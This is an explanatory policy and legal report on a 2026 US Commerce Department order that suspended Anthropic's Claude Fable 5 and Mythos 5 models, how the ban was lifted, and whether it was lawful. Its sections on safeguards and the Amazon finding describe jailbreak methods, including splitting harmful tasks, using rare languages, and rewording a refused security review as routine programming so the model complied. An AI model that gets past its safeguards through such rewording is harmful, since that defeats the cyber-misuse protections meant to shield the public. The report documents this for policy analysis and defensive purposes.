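# Executive Bans on AI Model Releases, Their Reversal, and the Credibility of Deployment Controls

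## What a release ban is and what makes one credible

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later.

A release ban is a government act, whether a formal order or only pressure, that stops a developer from offering a model to some or all users. The officials who imposed the June ban could lift it at their own discretion, without new legislation or a court ruling. Whether such a reversible control still shapes how companies build and release AI depends largely on what people expect. Developers decide months ahead how much to spend on testing a model and how widely to offer it, so they have to guess what officials will do on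 release day. A control is credible if developers, users and rivals expect officials to apply it consistently and on known grounds, and to lift it only when its stated conditions are met.

Two Commerce Department offices recur in the American cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls on dual-use goods and technology, which have both commercial and military uses, and it can forbid an export. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, but only with companies' consent, and it cannot keep a model off the market. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces this voluntary testing to memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Microsoft, Google and xAI had made similar agreements by May 2026.

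### What a government can stop, and what it can undo

Training an AI model produces its weights, the billions of numbers that, together with its software design, make up the working system. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, pointed out that a government could require a licence for the computing hardware, the training or the deployment, and that rules on deployment alone would miss some dangers, such as a rival state stealing a model from a poorly secured data centre. A release ban does not restrict training. Even an order to halt a training run would leave the company with the hardware and the half-trained weights, so it could later resume the run.

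The next stage is internal deployment, the company's own use of the finished model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes models that run inside companies with fewer restrictions than the public versions, have access to private code, and can sometimes launch new training runs. Officials can order a company to stop such use, but they would struggle to check that it had, because no customers or outside researchers are involved who could report a violation. They also cannot undo the work the model has already done, which may include part of the design of its successor. The June order partly covered this stage, since it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

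A developer may then offer the model to a few chosen partners, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers under the Project Glasswing programme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the wider practice of staged release, in which a developer gives access to progressively larger groups so that faults can be found while there are still few users. Access is easiest to control precisely during limited release, because the developer knows who its users are. For example, the government was able to approve the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26, four days before it lifted the controls altogether.

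Public access over the internet reaches far more people, but the developer keeps control of the model because users only send requests and receive answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model this way can monitor how people use it, limit or revoke their access, update the safeguards and shut the model down. A government can make the company use these controls. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that foreign customers can therefore lose such a model to an administrative order at any time, without notice. The order cannot recover the answers people have already collected, which may be enough to train another model, a practice known as distillation.

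Publishing a model's weights ends these controls, because anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and strip out its protections. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but determined users will find a copy elsewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases one-directional in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A company can open a closed model later but can never close an open one, so they conclude that developers of open models should set their warning thresholds lower before release.

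A release ban works on a hosted model at almost any time, but it works on open weights only if it is imposed before they are published. It also limits the spread of a capability only temporarily. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

In June, officials feared a failure of safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that keep a released model from helping with dangerous tasks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block harmful requests or answers.

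A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some are simple, such as splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces or asking in a language that was rare in the training data. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one task, while a universal one unblocks a whole class of tasks, so they call for very different responses. No developer knows how to prevent jailbreaks entirely, and one crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. If the existence of a jailbreak were enough to justify a ban, officials could ban every model on the market.

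A jailbreak's severity is best measured by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale on that principle and illustrates it with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that rates most jailbreaks of its own models as minor, but outsiders can repeat the comparison with existing tools.

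### Five instruments, from statute to telephone call

An American official who wants to keep a model off the market can draw on instruments of very different weight.

| Instrument | Who can reverse it | How fast | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Months to years | Yes, for conflict with the Constitution |
| Regulation | The agency that wrote it, or Congress | Usually months; export rules can change much faster | Usually, though less fully for export controls |
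| Executive order | The president, or a successor | A day | Yes, if it harms someone who can sue |
| Company-specific order | The department that issued it | A day | It depends on the statute behind the order |
| Informal request | Whoever made it | As long as a telephone call | Rarely, since there is no order to challenge |

Congress has passed no law on when the government may halt an AI system. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments across the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that seven had binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully specified when a stopped system may start again.

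Regulations are normally slow to make and to repeal because the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies work, requires an agency to publish a draft and take comments. Export controls avoid much of this process. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS relies, has its own exemption from the procedural act, as Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) notes. Export rules can therefore be short-lived. The Biden administration wrote a rule that put model weights under export control, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

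How closely courts review such decisions is less settled. Moloney (2025) finds only limited judicial review when BIS puts foreign companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, but Donohue (2026) sees courts growing less deferential on national security in general. The Commerce Department evidently expects some review, since its *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020) sets rules for protecting classified evidence it gives to judges in export-control cases.

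A president can issue or withdraw an executive order without anyone else's approval. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability), but ten days later Commerce acted against Anthropic under export law instead. Judges can still block a president's actions. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a dispute over military uses of Claude, and a federal judge blocked the directive a month later.

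The June ban ranks one level lower. It took the form of an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice from BIS or its parent, the Commerce Department, telling one company that it now needs a licence for a named export. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that these letters are attractive because they bind the company immediately, with no public comment. Commerce had used them fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never to cut off access to a running AI model.

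Whether a court will undo an order aimed at one company depends heavily on the statute behind it. In the same dispute over military uses, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* describes the first as allowing the Pentagon to act with no notice to the company and very limited court review. A district judge still struck down the designation under that law in August 2026, and an appeals court upheld the other designation in September. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) sets out the dates, which matter as much as the outcomes. Anthropic first won relief, a preliminary injunction, 17 days after it sued, so a ban as short as the one in June can end before any judge rules on it.

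The informal request ranks lowest. OpenAI delayed its model GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 because the government asked it to, and Perez finds no legal basis for the delay beyond the voluntary testing agreements. If developers come to need the government's consent for every release, the country will have de facto licensing, with no law that requires it and little for a court to examine.

### Five tests of credibility

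No statute lists what makes a release ban credible, so this report draws five tests from the overlapping complaints that lawyers, legislators and Anthropic made about the June order.

1. Known grounds: developers can tell in advance what brings on a ban. The June letter, by the account in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), gave no specific details of the security concern.
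2. Evidence proportionate to the action: a worldwide shutdown needs more behind it than a warning does. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, while David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon".
3. Equal treatment of similar models: rivals with the same weakness face the same control. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities, Rozenshtein noted three days into the ban.
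4. Stated exit conditions: the developer knows what will end the ban. Six days into it, four members of Congress from both parties were still asking Commerce for its criteria for restoring access, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).
5. Independent review: someone other than the official who ordered the ban checks it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and had needed none, S&P Global (2026) reported.

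Officials can fairly answer the first test by saying that publishing a jailbreak gives it to attackers. Anthropic's own severity scale assigns a technique the maximum score for discoverability once it is public. But Commerce could name the kind of danger without publishing the technique. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) asks for little more than that, namely public guidance on the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it and the likelihood that other models share it. Such guidance would largely meet three of the tests (known grounds, equal treatment and exit conditions) without helping attackers. The article concedes that Commerce may have only private, one-off letters to use unless the government is willing to consider broader AI safety rules.

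### Why reversibility is not a defect

The ban could have been serious despite its quick reversal in June. Officials who deal with a new technology often have to decide before good evidence exists, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma. They risk allowing serious harm if they wait and blocking something harmless if they act. A ban they can undo does less damage if it proves unnecessary, so it is reasonable to ask for less proof before a two-week suspension than before a permanent prohibition. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock's *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (2026) presents a more general form of this argument. It discusses a paper in which Winter and Bullock urge governments to build up their capacity to act while the risks of advanced AI are still deeply uncertain.

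Perez uses the red stop button beside an escalator to illustrate two mistakes: stopping needlessly and failing to stop when necessary. Anyone may press the button, and a needless press can injure riders. In February 2026, at a station near Boston, people walked past a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed it. He died ten days later. The law tolerates some needless stops because failing to stop is so much worse.

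A temporary ban also gives a developer time to fix the problem. During the June ban, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, though it also refuses harmless requests more often than before. The ban also had drawbacks. Customers lost a product overnight, and the Congressional Research Service reports renewed efforts in other countries to rely less on American technology.

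Lifting a ban damages credibility when outsiders cannot see how the decision relates to the reason for the ban. If a rival's model returns after passing a published test, a developer knows what to prepare for with its own model. There was no such test in June. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that Commerce had lifted the controls after reviewing the national-security concerns. Anthropic attributed the decision to its work with the government and its new classifier, but maintained that the original jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous.

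## The ban on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

The events behind the June ban began in April 2026, when Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to sell to the public. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks without human help. Anthropic offered it only to the partners of Project Glasswing, at first twelve US technology and finance companies, so they could repair their own systems before attackers had comparable tools.

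### The weeks before the launch

The number of partners with access grew quickly, reaching about 200 firms by early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Officials had approved 111 organisations, many overseas, but Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China.

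In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over this partner, while a source close to the company says Anthropic cut the partner off without any such threat. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and therefore before anyone had reported a jailbreak.

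Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the ban, that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the new model's safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic had warned at the launch that narrower ones were probably unavoidable.

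It is less clear what the government had agreed to. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who says Anthropic told officials about the June 9 release several times and met no objection. Anthropic itself has gone further and claimed explicit approval. Administration officials complain that the company failed to honour Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed a week before the launch. The order provided for a voluntary review of up to 30 days before a release, but AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported on July 1 that the framework was still unfinished, so Anthropic had hardly any procedure to follow or skip in early June.

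### Two products from one model

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity or biology, Claude passes it to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on launch day. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin, because a user who gets slightly past the filter still reaches only low-risk tasks. The margin was wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier Anthropic model.

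The safety of Mythos 5 depended mainly on Anthropic's choice of users, so its risks differed from those of Fable 5. By June 12, officials reportedly feared both that someone might use prompts to get around Fable 5's filters and that an untrustworthy partner might gain access to Mythos 5.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

During launch week, researchers at Amazon found that Fable 5 would do some security work it was meant to refuse if they presented the task as routine programming. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies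 called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Amazon's motives are unclear, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s*, cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for its view of the model, which would mean that Amazon did not volunteer the warning.

Accounts of the first hours of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration began early in the day and spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 pm call in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to tell him that a letter was coming, and Axios' *How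 the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that he did so at President Trump's direction.

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, almost three hours after the 90 minutes allowed in the telephone demand had run out, and took effect at once. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes its terms, based on a copy that Bloomberg News saw. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick cited export laws on civilian technology that a hostile military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these models called for them. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

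### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The letter therefore covered a Canadian in Chicago as well as one in Toronto, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking access from other countries.

To obey the order and keep serving Americans, the company would have had to know each user's nationality. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, points out that people open an account with little more than an email address and a registration form. The form does not ask for nationality, and a commercial VPN, which disguises where an internet connection comes from, defeats location checks. The order also would not have stopped an American from passing on the models' answers.

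Commerce could have drafted the order more narrowly. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy in the Biden administration, says in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that officials in that administration exempted most controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because they worried about the effect on business inside the United States. A similar exemption would have let Anthropic keep its foreign staff at work and serve customers in the country, though the company would still have needed a way to block users abroad.

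But the breadth may have been intentional. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising the letter would force the models offline, and that Lutnick said that was the goal. If the official is right, the department used a rule about foreigners to get the models withdrawn for everyone.

### Two accounts of the same dispute

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, published the administration's version on X the next day. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises the post. Sacks wrote that he was reporting what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a second reason for the ban, from an unnamed source.

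| Point in dispute | The administration and its allies | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the letter | Hours of talks from early on Friday | A call at 1 pm with a 90-minute deadline and no details |
| Response to the demand | Amodei refused either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| Seriousness of the bypass | It removed the barrier between a consumer product and a cyberweapon | It was narrow and gave users nothing that other models lacked |
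| Suspected Chinese access to Mythos | One of the reasons for the order | The White House never raised it in these talks |
| Link to the Pentagon dispute | None, and officials acted reluctantly | The order was a "misunderstanding" |

The accounts of the alleged refusal differ less than they seem to. In both, Anthropic spent Friday arguing that the bypass was minor, and Fable 5 was still on sale when the letter arrived. The administration's side calls this a refusal. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was to do nothing because the issue was not real. Sacks describes a choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it, but the eventual fix took more than two weeks, so Anthropic could have met a 90-minute deadline only by withdrawing the model.

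The suspicion about China is harder to assess. Albergotti could not establish which group had obtained access, how it had done so, or how the White House knew. The suspicion would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The partners who used Mythos 5 already had most of the abilities that Fable 5's filters were meant to block, so a way around those filters gave officials little new reason to cut them off. If the suspicion did influence officials, Anthropic spent the first day answering only part of the case against it.

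### How much the bypass gave an attacker

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who has served on several government advisory bodies, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but repaired the code when they reworded the request. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris regards all of this as routine work for people who defend computer systems.

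Anthropic later gave the same problems to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had identified. Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, at least eight in all, could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model in the test.

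This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's paper gave attackers nothing new. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covers only the flaws in that paper. It doesn't show how the same approach would have worked on harder code, where Fable 5 might have outdone the weaker models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, doubted that the approach would have gone far. He says in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise. In his view, only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully automatic attacks.

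Anthropic's description changed somewhat over the 18 days. On June 12, the company referred to a few minor flaws that were already public and did not mention the exploit code. On June 30, it disclosed the code and called the behaviour "a borderline case" for its safeguards, though it still considered the work routine and defensive.

### The open letter and the case for caution

Stamos organised an open letter that asked the administration to lift the controls. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter argued that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Chinese models could do the same work. Stamos feared a precedent that would stop American models from doing defensive security research. The signers were well placed to judge how useful such tools are to defenders, but they knew less about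 the bypass because, by Moussouris's account, they had not yet read Amazon's paper.

Anthropic had supplied part of the case for caution by telling the public for two months how dangerous Mythos was. Fable 5 was the same kind of model behind a set of filters. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

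Officials also had reason to distrust the testing. Amazon reported its bypass within two days of the launch, after others had spent thousands of hours trying to find one, and nobody knew how many more the public would find. In the same interview, Schneider says that even a thousand testers cannot predict what will happen once many more people have access. Each day the models stayed online would have given attackers more time to search for bypasses.

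McGuire thinks that these risks are real and that regulating them is hard, even for a competent government. He would have preferred that the company and the government work together to fix even a minor flaw. But he thinks controls this harsh make sense only against an actively hostile company, and he did not know whether this flaw needed a fix within half a day or could have waited for more discussion. The case for a same-day shutdown depends on how urgent the fix was, which neither the letter nor Sacks's post establishes.

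### How the ban ended

By Sunday, June 14, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. The first round of talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. According to press accounts from that week, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. A source close to the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that an "attitude fix" might be enough instead, if it meant officials no longer felt dismissed.

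In the later, more technical talks, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and it had to make more. The agency heads then gave their approval one after another.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a list of approved organisations. The list included more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Mythos 5 was the riskier product, but it returned first because its users were easier to vet. The new letter exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and every listed organisation, which fixed the problem that had made the first letter unworkable.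 Anthropic now had to check only whether a customer was on the list.

Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements "should circumstances change" and to alter the list at any time, according to the text quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 went back online on July 1. Mythos 5 remained limited to US organisations that the government had approved, even though the order requiring that approval was no longer in force. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials before readmitting other partners.

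### What Anthropic changed

The main technical change was the new classifier, which Anthropic claims has a block rate of over 99%. It raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many. Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been right about the effect on defenders but too pessimistic about whether the behaviour could be fixed.

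The security benefit is doubtful even if the classifier works as described. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. So for the cases in Amazon's paper, the change mostly affects which Claude model answers. The change would matter more if the technique could also have drawn stronger abilities out of Fable 5, and officials may have wanted to rule that out.

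CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both sets were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the US official's statement that CAISI had rejected the first fixes. Both can be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall and still wanted this gap closed. But if the original safeguards were already that strong, the case for a worldwide shutdown is weaker.

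Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

1. Early access: officials can test its most advanced models, and their safeguards, before a broad release, with Anthropic staff to help them.
2. Information: the company will report significant jailbreaks quickly and show officials its threat reports before it publishes them.
3. Research: it will supply staff and computing power for joint work on AI security.
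4. A common standard: it will work with the government and its competitors on voluntary security requirements for the whole industry.

Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, and none of it was needed to close the gap that Amazon had found.

### Exit conditions or a bargain

Sacks wrote publicly on June 13 that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, and officials told the company privately that the controls would end when it had dealt with their security concerns. A developer could reasonably read these statements as setting a condition for lifting the ban.

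Nobody had said, however, whether the patch had to stop the technique every time, nine times in ten or only in its most harmful uses. On June 18, four members of Congress asked for Commerce's criteria, a timetable and the name of whoever would decide, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They wanted an answer by June 26, and on that day Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter that partly restored Mythos 5. It credited the company with "significant progress", but another developer could not tell from that phrase how much progress is enough.

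In the same letter, Lutnick listed as a further consideration Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without explaining what that meant. A promise about future releases would not fix a bypass in a finished model, so its inclusion suggests that officials were also settling their wider relationship with the company, including the distrust left over from the Glasswing list.

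This evidence suggests that the two sides negotiated the terms. Officials stated a goal at the start and worked out what would satisfy it as they went along, which is understandable in a first case with no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the reversal but saw in the episode "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Other developers could learn from this case that cooperation helps, but not what standard their own models would have to meet.

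### The ban against the five tests

The ban did poorly on the criterion of known grounds, because before June 12 developers had no way of knowing that one narrow bypass could take a model off the market. Afterwards, an official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration before release. That is at least the beginning of a rule, but developers would need to know how the government measures that level. McGuire understood that the evaluation standards under the executive order were classified.

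The public evidence supported a demand for repairs much better than it supported a worldwide recall. The US official said that the government had run its own tests, but gave no results, so there may be stronger evidence that has not been published. Officials could also have taken the milder step of first asking Anthropic to search its records for real attacks, since it was keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks.

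Whether the government treated developers equally is harder to judge. Critics such as the R Street Institute objected that the same technique worked on GPT-5.5, which stayed on the market. The administration answered that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That distinction is coherent, because bypassing a model's filters matters more when the model is more dangerous. But nobody has shown publicly that the technique gave access to those dangerous abilities, and Jassy's warning had covered all the leading models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that officials did mean to hold other developers to a similar standard, though by a gentler method.

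The ban half met the test of exit conditions, because officials named a goal but no way to measure whether it had been met. Independent review came late and was only partial. CAISI and the NSA examined the fixes, which is more scrutiny than the original order is known to have received. But CAISI belongs to the department whose secretary signed the order, and the NSA had been pressing for export controls since before the launch.

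## Whether the June order was lawful, and who could challenge it

No judge ruled on the June order before Commerce withdrew it, so lawyers still disagree about whether it was lawful. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it "novel and uncertain". Both doubted that export law covers the ordinary use of a model over the internet.

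### From the statute to the letter

Congress gave the Commerce Department its present power over dual-use exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad, to whom and for what purpose. An exporter normally starts by checking the regulations' control list to see whether an item needs a licence. The list had no entry for model weights in June, because the administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have added one.

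Another route is Part 744 of the regulations, which restricts exports according to who will use an item and how. It also provides for "is informed" letters, which have usually concerned particular customers with suspected links to weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security.

Lutnick cited two provisions in the letter, and neither fits the order well. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, deals with military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. It might have supported a ban on serving a Chinese military intelligence agency, but it gives little support for cutting off a Canadian programmer.

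The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A new AI model fits that description much better. But the power applies to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period, and BIS has acknowledged that the June order went through no interagency review. Commerce could answer that the statute expressly allows interim controls by letter, but it would still have to show when and how the government had identified this technology.

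Anthropic also had a possible defence in § 734.7, which exempts software that is already widely available. Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days, although customers received only its answers, not the software. The defence works best if Commerce is right that using a model amounts to receiving it, since the public would then have received Fable 5 before the letter arrived. The defence would not have helped with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

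### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The letter covered sending the models out of the country and releasing them to foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. When a user in Toronto gets an answer from Fable 5, the export could be the weights, the answer, or access to the model.

The weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself and giving a foreign national a copy would very probably be an export. But the weights never leave the servers, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them directly rather than ordinary users. Rozenshtein points out that those employees may include the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

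An individual answer might also count as technology under the regulations, which define it as information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item. Controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so an answer that explained how to build such a tool could meet the definition, and the user would plainly have received it. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models but didn't specify a kind of answer or a controlled item that the answers might help someone build. Most answers have nothing to do with controlled items, so this theory supports filtering answers better than a shutdown.

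The order therefore depended mainly on treating remote access as an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as expanding laws about transferring technology to cover merely using it.

To cover foreign users inside the United States, Commerce needed the deemed-export rule, which applies to the "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable 5 user sees none of the model's weights, design or source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing, in which customers use someone else's machines, as a service outside the regulations.

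The deemed-export rule's treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. The rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why a similar possibility should make it a release to let people use a model whose code they never receive.

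Commerce's best reply is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Fable 5's answers and gains some of Fable 5's abilities without seeing the weights. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distilling its models. But distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so it gives Commerce a much stronger reason to control bulk use by suspected competitors than to treat one question from one person as a transfer of the model. Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce would have had to defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

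In January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. The vote is useful but not conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already has, and one chamber's vote does not change the law.

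The administration might instead have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which the Treasury runs most economic sanctions. Its wording is broader, and Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. However, the act forbids controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and it has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The administration would have needed this act's broader reach as well as the other statute's procedure.

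Even if remote access can be an export, Commerce still has to decide which models are dangerous enough to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches. Officials could ask whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, which was the basis of Anthropic's defence. Or they could act whenever a model has a sensitive ability, however common that ability is. Hoefer takes the second approach seriously because nobody can take back an ability that has spread. But almost every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so this approach could justify a letter to any leading developer. It is easier to administer, and Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards it unless someone publishes a standard.

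### Free speech and the encryption cases

The digital-rights group EFF objected to the order on constitutional grounds as well. It fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and sees the same constitutional problem in controls on AI models.

The best-known of those cases began when Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The government treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence. Bernstein sued, arguing that the requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before it occurs. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, reasoning that programmers use source code to communicate ideas to one another. The panel did not extend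 that protection to object code, which only instructs a machine.

The ruling is the precedent that critics of the June order cite most often, but it never became binding law. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government cut the case short by relaxing its encryption rules before they did.

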